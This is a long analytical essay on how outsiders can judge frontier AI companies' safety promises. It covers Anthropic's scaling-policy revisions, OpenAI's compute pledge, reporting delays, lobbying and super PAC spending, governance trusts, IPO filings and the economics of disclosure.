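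In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The table shows how the promise changed. The descriptions of the early exceptions come from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

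| Version | If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards | How rivals' behavior mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | It would pause training or delay release | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | It would not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
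| 3.0 (February 2026) | It made no general promise to pause | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards and it did not |

Before version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic held itself to a high standard that it could relax if a rival was reckless. Since then, it has started from a lower standard and may have to do more if it has a clear lead or its rivals are cautious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. One of them is security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, it added that it may also consider pausing in other situations, and it described that version's changes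 as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for the fourth safety level before training a model that belonged in the third, but in March 2025 it announced that it would not keep this commitment. Two months later, it applied its third-level safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) reported that evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. That month Anthropic also narrowed the third-level security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company gave technical reasons for both changes, but each removed a requirement shortly before or just as it would have applied.

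Anthropic kept its promise to introduce the third-level safeguards, which took work in many parts of the company. It had to run extra filters on its models, handle complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, and get partners who sold its models to do the same. Anthropic introduced the safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high. This promise was harder to keep than most, though much easier than a long pause would have been.

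Version 3.0 does poorly on several of the audit questions:

- The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting Anthropic's trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.
- Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know.
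- An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Experts from outside must review a report on the models' risks only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.
- The policy sets no penalty for a breach. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties under laws such as California's, so breaking the scaling policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

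### Why the company says it changed course

Anthropic's leaders gave several slightly different reasons. In the policy, the company described a collective action problem: if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

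Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the policy had worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable, such as getting Anthropic to build stronger defenses against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. But he thought the goals for the next levels were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well have models within two years that would require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He also thought the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgment about how dangerous its models were.

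Karnofsky had a further argument against pausing alone. A company may be unable to show that its model is safe, but also unable to convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic introduced the third-level safeguards, and despite a large controlled experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this position to look alarmist, and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund partly disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that the company would not get the same reaction by publishing a report that admits to high risk while carrying on.

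Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal stake in the company's success, but some of what he wrote was unflattering to it. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that it had bound itself. He also said he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. That admission may be the most useful statement in the debate for outsiders making forecasts, because he spent more than a year working on such a policy from inside.

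### Did people rely on the promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but says it broke promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. He still wants people to hold the company accountable, because the promise had won it recruits and quieted its critics.

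Much of the argument concerns Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had dismissed a critic by saying that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had only been describing the policy's conditions, not saying that the company would never change them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Mowshowitz quotes a fuller admission from another employee, Drake Thomas, who said that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. Thomas called this poor judgment, his own included, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting. An employee has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading. There is less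 evidence about particular people, and Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

The dispute reached a wider public in November 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had joined a coalition behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of safety-washing, that is, of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They acknowledged that its rivals were also racing to build superintelligence, but said only Anthropic presented itself as a safety company.

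Anthropic announced the February change and its executives discussed it with reporters, so "quietly" describes it poorly, though the word may fit some of the 2025 changes better. The signers included people who usually disagree about AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, also signed. Such a mixed group is unlikely to share one hidden motive, but they all signed the same text, and most had no inside knowledge of the policy. Their signatures therefore show how widely people distrust Anthropic but add little evidence about whether it broke its word.

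### Bad faith, new circumstances or a promise that never bound

Anthropic's leaders may never have meant to pause. They may have meant to in 2023 and changed their minds as conditions changed. Or they may have seen the policy from the start as a plan they could revise, and let others take it as a firmer commitment.

If Anthropic had made the promise in bad faith, it could have kept it on paper until it developed a model that meant it had to honor the promise or abandon it. Karnofsky predicted that a company that had made such a commitment just to look good would abandon it at that point. Anthropic dropped its promise earlier, accepting hostile headlines, and it had spent money and effort on the third-level safeguards. Both facts count somewhat against bad faith. But a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to withdraw promises it doesn't expect to keep, whether or not it made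 them sincerely.

The argument that circumstances changed is that Anthropic had hoped governments would turn policies like its own into law and that rivals would match them. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had misjudged how the environment would develop. But competition was hardly a surprise, since Anthropic had discussed the danger of rivals' models in the first version of its policy and had said it would be no excuse. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky said the poor prospects for regulation were not new either. Much of this looks like time inconsistency. The company could have foreseen in 2023 that pausing would be unattractive if others carried on, but the drawbacks were remote then and looked much closer by 2026.

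There is also some evidence that the promise never bound the company. Every version of the policy allowed for revision. When Karnofsky and the evaluation group METR first proposed such policies in 2023, they suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a review written before the change, argued that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it was misleading. This reading fits the policy's second version better than its first, in which the company wrote of binding constraints and made an exception only for extreme emergencies.

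Which of the three explanations is true matters a great deal for deciding how much blame Anthropic deserves, but less for predicting what it will do. Suppose Anthropic now promised to stop training if a model failed a test, even if its rivals continued. An outsider might put the chance of Anthropic keeping that promise at 5% if the old one was made in bad faith, 30% if circumstances changed, and 20% if the old promise was never binding. A harsh critic who gives these explanations probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% would put the overall chance at 13%. A sympathetic observer who gives them 10%, 45% and 45% would put it at 23%, so both should expect Anthropic to break the promise.

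They would disagree more about what Anthropic would do if its rivals also had to stop. If circumstances explain the change, Anthropic should accept a law or an agreement that binds everyone, and it should slow down when it has a clear lead, as version 3.0 requires. A company acting in bad faith would find reasons to do neither. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with almost any model, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Whether the six-week training delay of late 2026 meets that description is debatable.

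### Auditing OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. Even with a specific number, the promise was hard to check, because OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it would provide each year and outsiders couldn't see who used which computers. There was also no penalty for breaking it.

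Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team assigned to this work, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the promise has not yet come due and that other teams now do the work. But the promise was expensive to keep because computing power was scarce, and the evidence suggests that OpenAI did not make it a priority when the team asked for computing power.

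One of the White House commitments was to report publicly on new models, including their limits and the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. It had called the first release experimental and said that the documentation would come when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so a reader who took the promise to cover any public release would call the report late. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any on the market when they were made, and did not say whether an experimental version counted. A three-week delay is minor compared with a missing report, but it shows that a company can postpone a duty by choosing what to call a release.

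xAI and Meta both promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris meeting. xAI published only a draft, said it would produce a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and released its framework in August 2025. Writing a framework is cheap, so Meta's punctuality reveals little about what it would do under pressure, while xAI's lapse counts against it more. But xAI was a young company with a small policy staff, and disorganization could explain the delay as well as indifference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

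Bans on military use are a better test, because keeping them meant giving up more revenue as governments became major customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies had written these bans themselves and could rewrite them. Some of their leaders may have changed their minds because they came to believe that democracies needed the technology. Still, four companies with different owners and reputations all relaxed similar rules as the rewards for doing so grew, so an outsider should expect other voluntary bans to weaken under the same pressure.

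The institute names xAI and Mistral as companies that were already seeking military work. Counting only broken promises would rank them above the four that had once refused such work, and would give every company a reason to promise nothing. An audit should therefore record what each company does as well as whether it kept its word. By that measure, a company that kept a ban for several years and then dropped it showed more restraint than one that never had a ban.

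## Reading lobbying, ownership and money

A company can't rewrite a law when the rules become expensive to follow, as it can its own safety framework. A law also binds the company's rivals, so obeying it puts the company at less of a disadvantage. A company that wants limits, and worries only about being alone in following them, should therefore accept a law that imposes them on everyone. If it repeatedly fights such laws, it has fewer innocent explanations than a company that drops a voluntary promise.

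One innocent explanation for a company's opposition to the bills is that they were bad. An outsider can check this by reading what the company asked legislators to change. A company that wants the limits will usually suggest another way to impose them, while an indifferent one is more likely to ask for deletions, delay, or a national law that nobody has drafted yet.

### Where companies stood on four measures

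California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires published frameworks and reports of serious incidents but no audits. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 closely resembles SB 53. A federal preemption measure would have overridden state law by stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed it in 2025, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

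| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and said such rules should be federal | Opposed it |
| SB 53 | Endorsed it before the final vote | Lobbied against it, and asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Lobbied against it |
| RAISE Act | A co-founder criticized an early version; the company supported the signed one | Supported the signed version | Co-founded a trade group that opposed it |
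| Ten-year ban on state laws | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Its lobbyists backed it, according to press reports |

Anthropic has the best record of the three, but some of its support for regulation required little sacrifice. It wrote to the governor in favor of SB 1047 after persuading legislators to remove much of the state's power to penalize a company before a disaster. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban is somewhat better evidence of its intentions, because the company broke with most of the industry while the Senate was still deciding.

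OpenAI's position on regulation changed as legislation became more likely. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a license. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By July 2026 he was proposing certification again, this time through an international forum, so outsiders should wait to see how OpenAI responds when a legislator turns the idea into a bill.

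Supporting a safety bill doesn't guarantee that an AI developer will act carefully. Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, but his company xAI later missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework.

Federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent, which bills it lobbied on and which agencies it lobbied, but not which side it took. An outsider also needs to read the company's letters, the lists of supporters and opponents that legislative committees publish, and the positions of trade groups, which can oppose a bill while their members stay silent.

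Sometimes outsiders can't even tell which company was lobbying. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for safety testing 30 days before release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the period had been 90 days until lobbyists got it shortened, but doesn't identify their clients, so blaming a particular company would be a guess. Lobbying disclosures for that quarter could narrow the possibilities, but they would also include any company that lobbied for 90 days.

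### Gifts to political committees

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival super PAC networks. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Public First launched months later to counter it and says it wants tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

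The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that Bores had written an AI regulation bill, the RAISE Act, in the state legislature.

Exactly who paid matters. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI" and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, while Sledge names OpenAI's president and investors. Brockman, the president, can spend his own money on causes that OpenAI's board never discussed, but he is also one of the company's decision-makers. OpenAI supported the signed RAISE Act, while Brockman funded a network that fought the Act's author. An outsider predicting how OpenAI will treat the next state bill should give weight to both facts.

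The size of a gift is weak evidence of how strongly the donor feels. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each Anthropic founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price in the November share sale. Amodei's $1 million gift is the same proportion of that holding as $5 is of $100,000. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but even as a proportion of the remaining fifth, the gift is equivalent to only $25 out of $100,000. Which side a gift supports is more informative, since a donor who only wanted to look responsible would have no reason to pay for campaigns against people who write safety laws.

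Hidden spending can reveal more about intentions than public gifts, because it isn't meant to impress the public. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. That suggests the network expected voters to dislike the spending. It doesn't show that the donors are indifferent to safety, since they may think state laws are the wrong way to pursue it.

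Both networks also adjusted to public opinion. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost anyway.

### When a good cause is also good business

Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, and has said that it used fear to do so. His charge rests on the fixed costs of compliance. If a rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $60 billion would hardly notice, but a startup with revenue of $20 million would lose half of it. The large company might gladly pay $10 million to be rid of the startup.

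In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why some regulations win support from groups with different motives. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

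The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. One company can be both, since its leaders may fear the technology and also profit from the rules. Some opponents of regulation also have a financial interest in the outcome. Andreessen's own firm, for example, invests in AI companies and backs Leading the Future.

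Yandle's account therefore can't show that a company is insincere, but it does suggest where to look. Moral campaigners tend to care about a rule's purpose and leave its details to others, so a commercial interest is likely to show in the details. In 1977, for instance, Congress changed the Clean Air Act in a way that led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, at all new coal power plants, even those burning low-sulfur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have achieved the cleaner air environmentalists wanted at a lower cost. Producers of high-sulfur coal gained from the scrubbers, because power companies had less reason to switch to cleaner coal.

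Exemptions are one such detail. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they would not cover the startup in the example. In 2025 Anthropic proposed disclosure rules for companies with more than $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, according to PPC Land. Those thresholds weaken the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush startups, though the rules would still apply to a growing competitor long before it reached Anthropic's size.

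A better test is whether the rule would hurt its proposer most. If a rule would cost the proposer $2 billion and each rival $1 billion, a company interested only in beating its rivals wouldn't suggest it. Few real proposals meet this test, but a law requiring companies to protect their models from state-backed hackers might. Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't do this in time without pausing or drastically slowing development. Anthropic recommends such protection for the whole industry. Lobbying for a bill that made it compulsory by a fixed date would be far stronger evidence of the company's sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53.

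### The open-weights letter

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A company that publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and can't undo the release. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weights models. On July 24, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against such restrictions. The signers argued that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Twenty-five companies signed on the first day, and 77 organizations eventually did.

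OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that hadn't. Sacks wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop "until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes both men and adds that Anthropic had a particular grievance. The White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building an open model by distilling one of Anthropic's, which means training it on the Anthropic model's answers.

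Amodei replied on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models and that harmless ones were a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would shield American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop a hostile government or a terrorist. He instead wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the signers' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, a model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a defense would take years.

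Commercial interest alone can't explain Anthropic's refusal to sign, because its closest rivals shared that interest and signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models. Their signatures reveal little, because signing didn't commit them to publishing the weights of their best models. Refusing brought Anthropic several days of abuse. That is modest evidence that its leaders believe what they say about the danger, although the dispute with Moonshot may have given it a stronger commercial motive than the others had.

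The three measures are harder to interpret. Chip controls and action against distillation would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and chip controls would also reduce Nvidia's sales, so each side's principles match its interests. Compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too, which counts in its favor. But they would probably restrict open models more, because a company can pass by adding filters around a dangerous closed model, whereas anyone can remove the safeguards from an open one. Both someone who sincerely feared misuse and someone who wanted fewer open competitors would want that difference. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible and thought that restricting access might favor large AI companies.

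The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, and the company objected that other companies' models had the same abilities. The open-weights letter made a similar argument a few weeks later. The Next Web called Anthropic's position "extremely convenient", though it accepted that selling access to a model differs from giving it away for good.

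PPC Land recounts an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading AI labs or their allies urged the government every few months to ban open-source models. The source didn't say which labs. A dated proposal for such a ban from Anthropic would show that Amodei's denial was false, and one from OpenAI or Google would make their signatures look insincere. Without a document or a name, the report is a reason to investigate all the leading labs.

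### Who can remove the leaders?

A company's structure helps predict its conduct if it gives someone other than the executives the power to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving anyone this role. Outsiders can check who is able to dismiss a company's leaders, who chooses those people, and whether they have ever used the power. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

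| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of it | The board; the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of it |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The trustees elect their successors | The foundation's directors elect their successors |
| Are the guardians separate from the board? | Yes | Barely: nearly all of them sit on both |
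| Who can overrule them? | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | No shareholder vote can, but staff can threaten to leave |
| Have they used their power? | To choose directors, but not to remove a leader | To dismiss Altman in 2023, under the earlier structure; he was back in five days |

Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity, and in October 2026 the other trustees were a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to work through the directors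 they had chosen.

A formal power can also go unused. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats shortly before the share sale, and the trust had the right to fill four of them. One of those four had been vacant since May. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and stockholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could generally break a tie. So for at least five months the trust had the right to a majority but didn't have one. The trust agreement was also unpublished at the time, so outsiders couldn't check how stockholders might end the trust.

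The founders also have a say in who oversees them. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of general votes, disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

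OpenAI's foundation has more formal power. It appoints the company's whole board, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would largely be overruling themselves, which people rarely do. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board. This slightly overstates his role, since one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 kept his seat, but the current board seems very unlikely to try to dismiss him again.

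Gioino's article is about a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who doubt that such guardians help. They found only three companies that had given guardians power over investors, and the first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew the license of its Israeli partner. Unilever, the parent company, then overrode them by giving the partner permanent rights to sell there. Fried says OpenAI's directors fared no better in 2023, because Altman stayed and the people who worried most about safety left.

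Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, when he and Reiter wrote, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. He expects trustees who can lose their jobs to back off before investors get too angry. That may be good for investors, but it means the trustees are most likely to back down when safety would cost investors the most money, which is when outsiders would most want them to resist. If Mowshowitz is right about the later terms, the trustees now have to worry about founders and employees instead. Employees who fear a dangerous release may support the trustees, but those with their savings in Anthropic shares may not, and three cases are too few to show which is more likely.

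### What a stock-market filing adds

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over an important false or misleading statement in that document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Deliberate falsehoods can be crimes. Statements about votes, debts and contracts therefore deserve more trust in a filing than in a blog post. Vague praise for the company's own values deserves hardly any more trust in a filing, since a court is unlikely to find "we care about safety" specific enough to be false.

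Warnings in a filing differ from warnings elsewhere because lawyers include every danger they can think of. Investors sue companies for hiding dangers, but hardly ever for warning of dangers that never arrived. Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Lichtenberg quotes, is therefore weak evidence that its leaders worry about those risks.

By the same reasoning, a company that expected to give up large profits for safety would be wise to tell investors so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic instead played down its willingness to bear real costs, and said it would adopt most of the measures that Amodei had proposed in September only if the whole industry did. That is some evidence against expecting great sacrifices, although bankers selling shares prefer soothing language whatever the leaders intend. The filing was also an imperfect guide to what Anthropic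 would do, since five weeks later the company delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company had about $131 billion on hand, enough to afford a six-week pause. Its leaders knew when they signed the contracts that a two-year pause would be much harder to afford, because the company would still owe the payments while losing customers to rivals.

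Outsiders can't yet read such a document for OpenAI's planned share sale. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 and said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, outsiders will know more about Anthropic's debts and voting rules than about OpenAI's, and they shouldn't count the extra disclosure against Anthropic.

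## Reading safety reports, published tests and silence

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose their debts and voting rules, but no law requires AI companies to publish everything they know about the dangers of their models. Companies usually release a system card with a new model, but they decide most of what goes into it and sometimes publish it late. Outsiders therefore have to interpret what a company leaves out, as well as what it publishes.

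### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is probably empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hold back data about a product, provided the buyer can tell that he is doing so.

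Suppose three AI companies have good, middling and poor results on safety tests. If the public knew the results, its trust would be worth 100 to the first company, 40 to the second and 10 to the third. Publishing the results is free, and anyone can check them. The public gives a company that doesn't publish the average trust that such companies deserve.

| | Good company | Middling company | Poor company |
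|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the good company publishes | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| The middling company publishes too | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The good company gains by publishing, since 100 is more than 50. That lowers the average for the other two to 25, so the middling company publishes as well and gets 40. Only the poor company is still silent, and everyone can infer from its silence that it is the poor one. Economists call this process unraveling.

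### When silence means less

Publishing usually costs a company something. Suppose preparing a report and answering critics costs 35. The good company still publishes and keeps 65. The middling company would keep only 5 if it published, less than the 10 it would get if everyone assumed the worst about it, so it stays silent. Anyone who assumes that a silent company has poor results will then be wrong half the time.

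Criticism can be a large part of the downside of publishing a safety framework, and a specific framework gives critics more to use than a vague one. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, based on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

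Some facts would also help attackers. The California law lets developers black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. When a fact is missing, readers can ask who could misuse it. A company has a good reason to hide how it guards its models against theft, but it is hard to see what a thief would gain from knowing how often a model lied in tests.

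Unraveling also fails if the audience doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Outsiders won't notice that a result is missing if they have never heard of the test, and a company can avoid awkward results by not running the test. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to ask about. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that large developers in California must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

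A company may even keep quiet because it doesn't know what its audience wants, a case that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers. For example, a report that a model refuses most questions about viruses would reassure officials but put off biologists.

People can also misread silence when the conditions for unraveling do hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 212 students play 45 rounds of a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, silence should always mean 1. Players revealed nearly all the 4s and 5s, 89% of the 3s, 41% of the 2s and 6% of the 1s. When they said nothing, the number averaged 1.58 but the guesses averaged 2.02, so a player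 with a 1 gained by keeping quiet.

The guesses improved after the researchers showed players how often others had revealed each number. Someone who notices that an AI company has published no safety report should likewise find out how many of its competitors have published one.

### Late and missing reports

British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust after it delayed reporting on its safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro by three weeks in 2025, Fortune (2025) reports. Google answered that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The first report was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, a governance expert quoted by Fortune, called it "meager". Google published a longer one in late June.

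A missing report may mean that the tests found something alarming, or only that the company was in a hurry. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance of alarming results. A company with alarming results might release the model without a report 60% of the time, and a company with ordinary results 20% of the time. A missing report should then raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%. If a full report later shows ordinary results, haste becomes the better explanation. Haste still suggests that the company cared more about the launch date than about letting people check its work.

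A missing report is stronger evidence of alarming results where the law requires one, as California law now does whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Even a busy company has a strong reason to meet a legal deadline. If companies with alarming results miss the deadline 20% of the time and others only 2%, a missing report should raise the same outsider's estimate of the chance that the results are alarming from 10% to 53%.

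California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That brings AI companies closer to Grossman's apple seller, who could keep quiet but not lie, although the fines are small for a company with billions in revenue.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

An honest and complete report can still mislead if its tests don't measure safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues checked whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable.

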